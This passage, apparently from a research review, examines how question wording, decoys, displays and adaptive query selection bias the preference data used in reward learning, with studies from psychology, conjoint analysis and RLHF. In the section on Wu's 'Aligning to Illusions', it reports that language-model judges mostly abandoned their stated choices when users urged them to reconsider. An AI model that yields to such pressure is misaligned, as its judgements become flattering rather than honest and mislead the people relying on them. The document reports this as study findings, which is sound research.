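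Later systems have added more kinds of feedback, such as the adjustable targets that Chen and colleagues give clinicians. Each format presents a different set of comparisons. A ranking keeps earlier options on screen, which may help users judge an unfamiliar scale but exposes them to context effects that showing only two options avoids.

### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence from reward learning in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to make people's answers fit the learner's response model, instead of the usual approach of improving the learner by making its model fit people better.

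They focused mainly on two models of how people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Under the partial return model, people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip in which the agent's moves fall less short of the best it could have done. When moves have predictable results,

regret = best possible score from the start − (score during the clip + best possible score from where the clip ends)

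A delivery van that collects a coin while driving away from its destination does well on partial return but badly on regret.

Participants first learned a grid game in which a van lost points for each move and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long. In one experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. In another, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these and choose by it. A follow-up repeated this training but tested people in a different game. The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model's prediction.

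| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return: control, intervention | Match with regret: control, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 49%, 75% | 56%, 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54%, 76% | 69%, 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60%, 86% | 73%, 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55%, 65% | 70%, 69% |

Showing or teaching a quantity had a large effect on the answers. The training results are the least surprising, because the researchers told people which path counted as better, corrected their practice answers and then asked which path scored higher on the quantity they had learned. Showing the quantity is more relevant to interface design, since people used a number simply because it was there. A designer wouldn't normally know the user's true reward function, so they couldn't display these exact quantities, but any summary figure next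 to a clip might affect choices in the same way.

Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return, where the match rose by 10 percentage points. This result is fairly weak because the significance tests treat several hundred answers as independent observations, although they came from only nine people in each group. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants, who failed checks on attention or understanding.

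The effect of a new wording can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. The question did not significantly change how well answers fitted the target model, but it made them fit the regret model significantly better.

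People may also answer differently depending on what they think their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### Did the preference change, or only the answer?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people express preferences without changing their underlying reward function, and they see this as a way to improve the record. In most of their comparisons, including both reworded questions in the original game, the intervention made the learned reward function more likely to produce near-optimal behaviour. If a person has a fixed goal and the learner misinterprets their answers, influencing those answers can reduce the error.

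However, the researchers assumed, but did not test, that the underlying reward stays the same. They taught everyone how many points each event was worth, so participants were applying someone else's goals. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that the interventions simply taught people the points more thoroughly. If that were true, the same group's answers should have fitted both models best, and they didn't.

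The survey after the training experiment offers some support for their interpretation. People who had learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with that rule 4.2 out of 7 on average, while people who had learned the regret rule rated theirs 6.3. The two groups' answers matched their respective rules about equally often, so people will apparently follow a rule even when they only partly agree with it.

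When nobody has assigned the goal, it is harder to tell a change in preference from a change in how it is expressed. Suppose the manager picks Fast when the warehouse system's question is which policy gets better results this shift, but would have picked Careful if the question had been which policy shows better judgement. A manager with a settled weight may simply be answering two different questions, while a manager without one may have formed a weight in response to the question.

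The learner would record the same number in both cases, but a manager whose preference hadn't changed might object once the robot started work, while one who had formed a new preference might be satisfied. Asking the neutral question again after a delay would help distinguish the two, since a return to the earlier answer would suggest that only the expression of the preference had changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not include such a follow-up.

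## Are the most informative questions also the easiest to bias?

A decoy, a stretched axis or a reworded question should matter most to a user torn between two policies, since someone who strongly prefers Careful will probably pick it anyway. Adaptive learners choose questions whose answers they can't predict, and users are often torn on those. So a learner that chooses informative questions may also be choosing the ones whose answers are easiest to influence.

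### A shared factor

Under the logistic response model, the curve that turns utility into choices is steepest where the two policies are equally good. Its slope at any point is b × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking Fast. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the user becomes certain. A small context push c towards Fast therefore changes the answer by about

change in p = b × p(1 − p) × c

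The information in an answer depends on the same slope, because an answer helps to locate w only if users with slightly different weights would answer differently. When w rises by a small amount, the utility gap rises by D times that amount, so p rises by b × D × p(1 − p) times that amount. Here D is the difference between the policies in speed plus their difference in safety, or 0.8 for Fast and Careful. Statisticians square this rate and divide it by the variance of the answer, p(1 − p). The result is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely repeated answers determine an unknown number:

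information = b² × D² × p(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to Fast and Careful, with b = 10 and a push of 0.08 towards Fast.

| Tradeoff weight w | P(Fast) without the push | P(Fast) with the push | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 16.0 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 83% | 13.7 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 92% | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 98% | 2.4 |

A push of 0.08 is fairly large. The average decoy effect in the 1982 experiment corresponds to about 0.036, and some effects are smaller. In *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, people chose the healthier of two foods 50 per cent of the time when neither stood out, 53 per cent when it was the more eye-catching and 47 per cent when the other food was. That would be a push of about 0.015 in the warehouse. The effect was similar whether people found the healthy food tastier or less tasty,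 but this doesn't test the formula, because people picked the healthy food 71 per cent of the time in one case and 29 per cent in the other, and p(1 − p) is the same for both.

A larger change in the answers doesn't necessarily produce a larger error in the record. If the learner asked about Fast and Careful many times and ignored the push, it would overestimate w by c/D, or 0.1, for every user in the table, recording 0.6 for the user at 0.5 and 1.0 for the user at 0.9. A shift of two percentage points in the answers is enough to cause this error for the user at 0.9 because, among users that certain, even a large difference in w changes the answers only slightly.

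In practice a learner combines answers to different questions, and the informative ones have more influence on the estimate. For small pushes, the error is roughly

error in w = sum of (information × c/D) / sum of information

with one term for each answer. Suppose an indifferent user answers the same number of questions about Fast or Careful as about Sprint or Fast. The questions about Fast or Careful carry about four times as much information. A push of 0.08 that affected only those questions would raise the recorded weight by about 0.08, while the same push on only the Sprint or Fast questions would raise it by about 0.04. The push does more harm in the informative question because the learner relies on that question more.

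### Decoys when one option is clearly better

If the formula is right, a context effect should shrink as one option becomes clearly better than the other. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) tested this with decoys in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*. Earlier experiments had mostly used options of about equal value, so people lost little by switching. Farmer and colleagues varied the difference in expected value between two gambles and made each the target in turn, meaning the one the decoy was meant to help. They measured how much more often people chose the target than the competitor.

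In their first experiment, 47 students and staff saw the chance of winning and the size of the prize as coloured squares in a grid. They could view only one gamble at a time and had five seconds in total to view them. The gambles had expected values between 8 and 17, and the two in each pair differed by 0, 3, 6 or 9. The decoy had a significant effect at differences of 0 and 3 but not at 6 or 9.

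A second experiment, with 143 students, used percentage differences of 0, 20, 100 and 300. For example, a 59 per cent chance of 17 points appeared alongside a 42 per cent chance of 24, 29, 48 or 96 points. One group saw grids, another read sentences, and a third judged which rectangle was largest. These participants saw all the options together and had no time limit. The table shows where Farmer and colleagues found a significant decoy effect.

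| Display | No difference | 20% | 100% | 300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rectangles | No | Yes | No | Reversed |

The reversal with rectangles probably reflects inattention. People chose the wrong rectangle only 35 times in 2,496 trials, and 31 of those times they chose the decoy.

With grids, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. Its standardized size was 0.60 when the gambles had equal expected value and 0.40 when one was worth four times as much. One possible reason it persisted is that expected value, which Farmer and colleagues acknowledge using as a stand-in for utility, is an imperfect measure of what people want. A cautious person might prefer an 83 per cent chance of 12 points to a 42 per cent chance of 96, or at least find the choice difficult. Every trial also included a decoy, so the study didn't measure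 how close each choice would have been without one. The results at the larger differences in expected value are also fragile. With grids, the effects at 100 and 300 per cent were significant only after the researchers excluded people who often chose the decoy, as was the effect at 100 per cent with sentences.

The decline supports the idea that close choices are easier to influence, but the logistic formula isn't the only possible explanation. Farmer and colleagues favour the one described earlier, that people also use rankings when they can't calculate values exactly. Suppose someone knows only how the three gambles rank on each attribute. Three orders of overall value are possible, and the target beats the competitor in two of them. The rankings are useful evidence when the values seem close, but add little when one gamble is obviously worth more.

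Other experiments on the same question give mixed results. *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect* found that people preferred the target until it cost 8 per cent more than the competitor. This is compatible with Farmer and colleagues' results because a decoy can keep changing a few choices after most people have stopped preferring the target. But *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), in which each person made a single choice under risk, found no decoy effect.

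### Wide pairs and confident users

For a single pair of policies, the users whose answers are most informative are also the easiest to push. But a learner choosing a question has to compare different pairs, and the relationship is weaker across pairs because information grows with the square of D, while D doesn't appear in the formula for the change in p. The next table is for an indifferent user and a push of 0.08 towards the first policy named. The last column shows the error that would remain if the learner asked only that question.

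| Query | D | Picks of the first policy, without and with the push | Information | Eventual error in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint or Careful | 1.2 | 38%, 57% | 34 | 0.07 |
| Fast or Careful | 0.8 | 50%, 69% | 16 | 0.10 |
| Fast or Brisk | 0.04 | 50%, 69% | 0.04 | 0.50, the maximum |

Asking about Sprint or Careful yields twice as much information as asking about Fast or Careful, yet the push changes the answers by about the same amount and causes a smaller error. Asking about Fast or Brisk is worst in every respect. Utility balance and volume removal score that question as highly as Fast or Careful, so learners that use those rules are more exposed to bias than learners that maximize information gain.

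This advantage depends on the push being the same size for every pair, but a stretched safety axis exaggerates large differences in safety more than small ones. With the axis from the earlier example, the learner would record 0.33 after asking an indifferent manager about Fast or Careful and 0.32 after asking about Sprint or Careful, so the wider pair would offer no protection.

Information gain also gives some protection because it favours questions that users can answer confidently, and a small bias hardly changes a confident answer. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, it led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially in early queries.

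This protection weakens as the learner's guesses converge. When the guesses are 0.3 and 0.7, a user at either weight would follow their preference between Fast and Careful 83 per cent of the time. When the guesses are 0.45 and 0.55, they would do so only 60 per cent of the time, and a push of 0.08 towards Fast would raise this to 77 per cent for the user at 0.55. A learner that only needs to find the best policy may reach this stage sooner. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) describes such a learner, which includes its current favourite in every query to avoid wasting questions on poor options. Its questions are likely to compare the favourite with options it rates almost as highly.

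Some users may not fit the model at all. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* examined conjoint surveys, in which people choose between profiles described by several attributes. The most common strategy was take-the-best, in which people decide by the most important attribute on which the options differ and ignore the rest. A manager who put safety first would always pick Careful over Fast, even if the learner predicted a 50% chance of each. A push would change the choice only if it changed which attribute the manager considered first.

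### Why a learner may need close decisions

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that, in the setting they study, avoiding close decisions altogether would make it impossible to learn a person's exact tradeoff. In their main example, an observer knows each patient's probability of a heart attack and watches an emergency doctor decide whom to treat for one. The doctor treats anyone whose probability reaches a certain threshold, which reflects how the doctor weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. The observer tries to infer this threshold from the doctor's decisions.

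Any doctor would treat a patient who was certainly having a heart attack and not treat one who certainly wasn't. Such cases reveal nothing about the threshold, however many the observer sees. If some cases are uncertain, the observer can find the threshold from m decisions, where

m = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and d is the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

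They conclude that their result is compatible with Bıyık and colleagues' preference for easy questions. Decisions near a person's threshold are probably the hardest to make, but identifying the threshold exactly requires them, so designers have to trade ease against precision.

A warehouse manager who never made mistakes would always pick Fast over Careful, whether their weight was 0.6 or 0.9. To tell these weights apart, the learner would need a query whose point of indifference lies between them, such as Sprint versus Fast, which has its point of indifference at 0.625. A push of 0.08 could change this manager's answer only if the two options differed in utility by no more than 0.08. The more precisely the learner tries to determine the weight w, the more of its questions must have a utility gap that small.

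The theorem doesn't directly apply to a logistic learner, because random variation in the answers is also informative. A user at 0.6 picks Fast over Careful 69 per cent of the time, and a user at 0.9 picks it 96 per cent of the time. Enough answers to that one question would therefore distinguish them, but only if the learner has the right response curve. A learner that chooses queries by regret doesn't need an exact weight. If the warehouse can run only Fast or Careful, the decision is difficult only when the manager's weight is close to 0.5.

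### Swapped choices and reversed labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The paper includes experiments on people, language models acting as judges, and reward models, which learn from comparisons to score replies.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot replies to choose between. On half of the trials, participants then explained their choice on a page that showed only the reply they had picked. On four trials per person, however, the page showed the other reply under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

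The explanations suggest people were less oblivious than this figure implies. In 21 per cent of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the substituted reply, and in about 36 per cent it was too vague to match either. But in another 35 per cent it matched the participant's original choice, which was no longer on screen. These participants may have remembered their choice without reading the new text closely, or noticed the swap without mentioning it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected.

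Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment shows that people can overlook an error in the record of what they chose, but not that context changed the choice itself. Wu also didn't compare close pairs with clear ones in this experiment.

Tests of model judges come closer to that comparison. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between replies and explain their choices, then calmly told them they had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. Social pressure was far more effective. When Wu stated the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91 per cent among the 13 models with valid data.

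Some of the judges seem to have detected the false statement by checking it against their own earlier explanation. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six others still rejected it almost every time. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

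The models were also more likely to accept the false statement when Wu classified their initial preference as weak, which fits the idea that close judgements are easier to influence. But a preference counted as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, and a model can disagree with a human confidently.

For the reward models, Wu reversed some of the labels in a dataset of about 160,000 pairs before training. Reversing a random 10 per cent reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive, and halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed. For the larger model, it halved at about 33 per cent. Wu then had the versions of the smaller model trained on reversed labels select the best of up to 64 replies. Those trained with half the labels reversed did no better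 than random selection, although the scores they assigned kept rising as they had more replies to choose from.

Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, but reversing them on the 30 per cent with the closest preferences nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, errors in the clear pairs changed the preferred reply in 23 per cent of test pairs, while errors in the close pairs changed it in 40 per cent.

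The p(1 − p) formula doesn't predict this result. In the warehouse, changing one answer from Careful to Fast multiplies the odds of w = 0.7 against w = 0.3 by about 25, however sure the user was. Closeness there affects how easily a push changes the answer, but not how much harm the changed answer does. Wu's finding probably has more to do with how neural reward models learn from text, and Wu suggests that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what these models learn. Wu's test was also extreme, because it reversed every label in the closest group, while a push of 0.08 would change at most about 20 answers in 100. If the finding extends to reward models for robots, context effects would most often change close answers, where each change would also do the most harm.

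### The missing experiment

The claim that informative questions are easier to bias draws on two literatures that have mostly developed separately. Psychologists have measured context effects using options they chose themselves, while machine learning researchers have compared selection rules without measuring context effects. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) connects the two subjects in theory by deriving how many queries a learner needs when choices depend on the other options shown. But no published experiment appears to have varied the selection rule and measured how much a decoy or a change of display then affected people's answers.

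The closest evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, in which researchers estimate people's tradeoffs from repeated choices between described options. An efficient design uses the set of questions that should give the most precise estimates. In 44 experiments covering two product categories, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008, *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*) found that people answered less consistently as design efficiency increased. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* found that the mental demands of an efficient design made respondents more likely to use shortcuts, especially if they couldn't read.

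Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily easier to push, though. In the logistic model, inconsistency means a lower b, and halving b from 10 to 5 would reduce the effect of a 0.08 push on an indifferent user from 19 percentage points to 10. Efficient questions would be easier to bias only if people relied more on context when a question was hard, which would make c larger. Simonson's theory that undecided people look for a reason to choose suggests they might rely on it more, and the use of shortcuts is consistent with that theory. But neither study of efficient designs measured c.

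Adaptive questioning also shows each person a different set of options. In a separate article in the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, Louviere et al. warn that this can create apparent differences between people, and they regard it as a potential problem for all adaptive methods. For example, someone who sees mostly high prices may seem more or less sensitive to price than someone who sees mostly low ones.

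Bıyık and colleagues' user study already has half of the design needed to test this, since the same participants answered questions from two selection rules, one of which gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. Making one of the two clips more eye-catching in a random half of the questions would show whether this shifted answers more under one rule than the other.

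## Does adaptive selection distort the record when answers are unbiased?

Adaptive selection can bias an estimate even if users have fixed preferences, context doesn't affect them, and the errors in their answers average out to zero. The learner uses earlier answers to choose each new question, so the questions depend on the errors in those answers. Statisticians call the resulting distortion endogeneity bias.

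The best-known demonstration comes from market research. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studied adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a commercial survey method from Sawtooth Software. ACA shows a respondent two products and asks how much better one is than the other, so each answer is a rating and not just a choice. It selects pairs by utility balance, which here means looking for a pair whose rating is expected to be close to zero.

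### A motor and a bumper

Hauser and Toubia start with a product that has two optional features. Suppose the warehouse could fit its robots with a faster motor, worth 6 points to the manager, and a padded bumper, worth 4. The motor's share of the total, 0.6, is much like a tradeoff weight. The learner's first query is how much more the motor is worth than the bumper. The true answer is 2, but the manager is equally likely to answer 3 points too high or 3 points too low, so the learner records either 5 or −1.

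The second question is about one feature on its own. Utility balance selects whichever feature seems to be worth less, because its rating should be closer to zero. If the first answer was 5, the learner asks about the bumper, hears 4, and adds 5 to get a value of 9 for the motor. If the first answer was −1, it asks about the motor, hears 6, and concludes that the bumper is worth 7. (The second answer could also contain an error, but that error would average out.)

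| First answer | Second question | Estimate for the motor | Estimate for the bumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bumper | 9 | 4 |
| −1 | Motor | 6 | 7 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| True value | | 6 | 4 |

On average, both estimates are 1.5 points too high. If the learner had always asked about the bumper second, its estimate for the motor would have been either 9 or 3, which average to the correct 6. The adaptive rule never produces the 3, because a low first answer leads the learner to ask about the motor directly. The error then raises the bumper's estimate instead.

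Hauser and Toubia prove that this model always overestimates both values, and the smaller one by a larger percentage. In the example, it overestimates the motor's value by 25 per cent and the bumper's by 38 per cent. The tradeoff between them changes much less, since the motor's share is 0.58 in the average estimates instead of 0.60.

### The winner's curse

With ten features, the learner may have more than a thousand questions to choose from. A question's predicted rating can be near zero because the two products are about equally good, or only because of errors in earlier answers. The learner always picks the question with the predicted rating closest to zero, so it tends to overestimate how evenly matched those two products are.

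Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to pay too much. In ACA, the respondent's rating tends to be further from zero than the learner predicted, and the learner's corrections raise its estimates on balance.

Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 identical respondents who each answered 20 questions about a laptop bag to measure the effect. The ten features, one of which was a lower price, had true values from 10 to 100. The learner overestimated the least important feature by 18 per cent and most of the important ones by about 11 per cent. When they rescaled the estimates to remove the general inflation, the remaining errors were between −1.0 and 5.6 per cent.

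Even errors of that size could affect a decision. The lower price was among the features the learner overestimated most, which made respondents seem more reluctant to spend than they were. Their estimated willingness to pay for the most valuable feature was $142, but the true figure was $150. A company that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

Four further tests support the winner's curse as the cause. The table compares three of them with ordinary ACA for features with true values between 0 and 100.

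| How the learner chose its questions | Average error in the estimates |
|---|---|
| By utility balance | 4.21 |
| At random from the same pool | 0.11 |
| By utility balance, with the same number of features on each side | −0.25 |
| By utility balance, but with new errors drawn for the same questions | 0.20 |

Only the first error is statistically significant. Putting the same number of features on each side removes the general inflation because an unexpectedly large rating raises some values and lowers others. Drawing new errors for the same questions breaks the connection between the questions and the errors, so asking these questions causes the bias only if the learner chose them in response to the same errors.

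In the remaining test, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that researchers could mistake this growth for a real change in preferences. Evidence that people construct their preferences while answering calls for the same caution, since an estimate can rise steadily during a session even if their preferences never change.

### Laptop bags and real respondents

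The evidence from people is harder to interpret. An earlier study of the same laptop bag randomly assigned 80 people to adaptive questions and 88 to a fixed set. Values estimated from 16 questions per person were 42 per cent higher on average in the adaptive group. That group appeared willing to pay about $28 for a handle, compared with $16 in the other group, so the two methods would lead to opposite advice about a handle priced at $20.

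This difference was much larger than the simulation predicted, and it varied between features. The estimated value of a larger bag was five times as high in the adaptive group, while the value of a logo was 24 per cent lower. The percentage differences tended to be larger for less valuable features, as the theory predicts, but the pattern was weak and not statistically significant. Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991 that respondents try to use the whole rating scale, which would also inflate the estimates when every pair is nearly balanced. The comparison therefore suggests that adaptive and fixed questions can produce quite different records, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the winner's curse.

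Utility balance also makes ratings less informative. In simulations, ACA was 26.5 per cent less efficient than a fixed design. If every question were perfectly balanced, a manager with values of 6 and 4 would give the same ratings as one with values of 12 and 8. Response errors in the laptop study were 16 per cent larger with adaptive questions, although some researchers had hoped that harder questions would make people answer more carefully.

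Overall, Hauser and Toubia put the endogeneity bias at about 12 to 18 per cent. They consider this modest because response errors in the laptop study were about 21 per cent of total utility. Unlike a bias, however, errors in individual answers partly cancel out.

### Cutting down the possible weights

These results apply to ratings selected by utility balance. Most of the learners described so far ask for choices instead, and close choices can be very informative. Hauser and Toubia also checked polyhedral question selection, an adaptive method for choices, and found no comparable bias.

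The polyhedral method tracks all the weights consistent with the user's answers. In the warehouse, these initially range from 0 to 1. If the user picks Fast over Careful, only weights from 0.5 to 1 remain, and the learner looks for a pair of policies between which a user with a weight near the middle of that range would be indifferent. When there are several weights to learn, the remaining possibilities form a polyhedron, a many-sided solid. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes two principles for choosing a question. A user whose weights were at the centre of the polyhedron should be nearly indifferent between the options, and the answer should cut the polyhedron across its longest axis, along which the learner is most uncertain.

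Hauser and Toubia simulated 200 respondents who each answered 16 four-option questions. They grouped the features by true value and compared the errors from adaptive questions with those from a fixed design. The errors did not differ significantly in any group, and the adaptive questions were about 3 per cent more efficient. A test of this size could miss a small bias, and the simulated respondents chose exactly as the logistic model assumes. The result is still good evidence that adapting questions to earlier answers doesn't have to produce errors as large as those in ACA.

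The original polyhedral method, however, can't recover from a mistaken answer. If a user with a weight of 0.45 picked Fast by accident, the learner would discard every weight below 0.5, and no later answer could bring those weights back. Toubia and colleagues solve this by assuming that people pick the better option only with some fixed probability. If that probability is 80 per cent, the half of the range below 0.5 keeps a 20 per cent chance of containing the true weight. In simulations, this version was significantly more accurate than the original in 9 of 16 conditions and at least as accurate in the rest. Newer methods don't always allow for mistakes. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for example, assumes a single true utility function and answers without errors.

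### Why a Bayesian can ignore the selection rule

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that researchers can ignore endogeneity once they have collected the data. Their argument relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity.

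In an adaptive survey, the data include the questions as well as the answers. For a user with weight w,

P(questions and answers | w) = product over rounds of P(answer | question, w) × P(question | earlier questions and answers)

The second factor doesn't depend on w, so it cancels out when the learner applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the warehouse learner asks about Sprint because the manager picked Fast. The manager's weight influenced that pick, but the learner has already counted the pick as evidence. Given the pick, it would have asked about Sprint whether the weight was 0.3 or 0.7.

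The same researchers published a shorter version of their reply in conference proceedings from Sawtooth Software (2008), the company that sells ACA. It includes a simulation with two features whose true values are 1 and 2. Each respondent rates both features, and the learner then selects a third question by utility balance. The estimates averaged 1.198 and 2.406. Both are about 20 per cent too high, so the tradeoff between the features is almost unchanged. Despite this bias, the likelihood for any one respondent is the same as if the questions had been fixed in advance.

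The disagreement is mostly about what an estimate is for. Hauser and Toubia want to know how the estimates would average out if many people with the same preferences took the survey. Liu and colleagues want to know what one person's answers reveal about that person. If a Bayesian learner has the right response model and its starting probabilities match its users, the true weights of the users for whom it records 0.6 will average 0.6, however it chose the questions. Its estimates can still be wrong on average for users with a particular true weight, which matters to a designer choosing a selection rule for thousands of people. In their reply, Liu and colleagues accept that simulating many repetitions is useful for designing a study.

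### Keeping every answer

Liu and colleagues' argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions. If the learner discarded the manager's pick of Fast, the question about Sprint would itself be evidence about w, and the likelihood would have to account for it.

Hauser and Toubia's simulation with 1,000 respondents did not meet this requirement. According to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, the simulation used respondents' initial ratings of the features to select questions but left those ratings out of the estimates. This omission can't fully explain the bias, because the motor-and-bumper example and Liu and colleagues' simulation both use every answer. Toubia and colleagues later accepted the requirement in a study of 2,255 wine consumers, where they used the initial ratings both to select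 questions and to compute the estimates.

Discarding answers is particularly risky for systems that combine data from many users. Suppose managers differ in how much they value the motor and the bumper but never make mistakes in their answers. The learner would ask about the motor only if a manager valued it less than the bumper, so the average of those answers would understate how much managers in general value the motor. In one of Hauser and Toubia's simulations, this effect made the combined estimates 41 per cent too low.

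Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument from ratings to choices. They show that estimates approach the true values as the sample grows if the first questions don't depend on the user's preferences and the analysis includes every answer. They also simulated 10,000 people choosing transport subscriptions from 16 successive menus, with the first two menus selected at random. When the first questions did depend on the user's preferences, the estimates were biased, but the bias shrank as each person made more choices. Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, in *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, acknowledge that including each user's entire history, as the second condition requires, may not be feasible.

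### When the response model is wrong

The argument also holds only if P(answer | question, w) is correct. A response model that leaves out context effects is wrong whenever context affects an answer, even if the learner keeps every answer. The selection rule still cancels out of the formula, but it determines which questions the learner asks and therefore which context effects enter the record.

Suppose two managers both have a weight of 0.5. The system's clip of Sprint is unusually eye-catching, which creates a push of 0.08 towards Sprint whenever it appears with Fast. There is no push between Fast and Careful. The learner first asks each manager to choose between Fast and Careful. Both are indifferent, so they choose at random. One picks Fast, and the learner then repeatedly asks that manager about Sprint and Fast. The other picks Careful, and the learner keeps asking about Fast and Careful.

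With the standard response model, the learner would eventually record a weight of 0.70 for the first manager and 0.50 for the second. The only original difference between them was one random choice. If the response model included the push, both records would approach 0.50. A real learner would ask a wider mix of questions, which would probably shrink the difference, but there would be no reason to expect the difference to approach zero unless both managers ended up with similar questions.

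Recent work treats this weakness in the response model as a practical problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a term for how strongly each feature influences an answer, because the usual model doesn't explicitly represent attention. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates respondents who depart from the assumed model in three ways and finds directional biases in the learned weights.

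*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) provides the most relevant result with real users. It uses a set of AI personas to predict how a person will answer questions. With simulated users who fitted the model, choosing the most informative question at each step reduced prediction error fastest. With real users, this worked best when the learner could ask only a few questions, but a fixed set of varied questions could do better when the learner could ask more. The paper's explanation is that adaptive selection can settle too early on the wrong kind of persona and then choose questions that are informative only if that guess is right. The study measured how well the system predicted answers, so it provides indirect evidence about tradeoff weights.

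### Moral preferences that change or don't fit

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares adaptive and random questions when users' preferences are unstable or the learner's model is wrong. Its main example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. It cites a study in which people compared such patients in ten daily sessions, and the weights many participants gave to patients' features varied considerably between sessions. On some repeated comparisons, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

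Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people for each condition, each of whom answered up to 50 comparisons. The learner fitted a weighted sum to their answers, and the researchers tested how well it predicted 1,000 new choices. One adaptive method selected questions by information gain, and the other chose the comparison where the learner estimated the person was closest to indifferent, much as utility balance does. The table shows how information gain performed.

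| Simulated condition | Accuracy of information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences simplify after 10 answers, 5 features | Higher within about 10 more questions |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Often similar or lower for the rest of the session |
| User follows if-then rules, few features | Similar or lower |
| Random errors in the answers | Higher, even with large errors |
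| Weights vary randomly from question to question | About the same in most cases |

Adaptive selection can therefore handle ordinary mistakes fairly well. It has more trouble with a lasting change of preference, because answers given before the change affect both the estimate and the choice of new questions. Random selection also keeps the outdated answers, but its new questions don't depend on them. The adaptive methods had the most trouble recovering from the most drastic change, which replaced all the weights.

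The researchers programmed each lasting change to happen at a set time, regardless of what the learner asked. Their simulations therefore show how a learner performs when preferences change, but not whether its questions cause the change. The researchers also measured accuracy, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the recorded weights were biased in a particular direction.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that when early instability is expected, a learner could ignore the first few answers or give them less weight. But if those answers influenced later questions, leaving them out would violate Liu and colleagues' condition. Treating them as evidence of the user's current preference would also be wrong. A learner could avoid both problems by treating early answers as evidence of the user's preference at the time, but it would then need a model of how that preference changes during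 the session.

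## Do earlier questions change later answers?

Questions may change the preferences of real users, unlike those of the simulated users that Keswani and colleagues programmed. Users can judge the options in one question against those in the previous one, and choosing a policy can change how much its strengths seem to matter. A user who answers many similar questions may also adopt a rule for answering them and stop weighing speed against safety. A learner that assumes a fixed w can't represent these effects.

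### The price of speed in the last question

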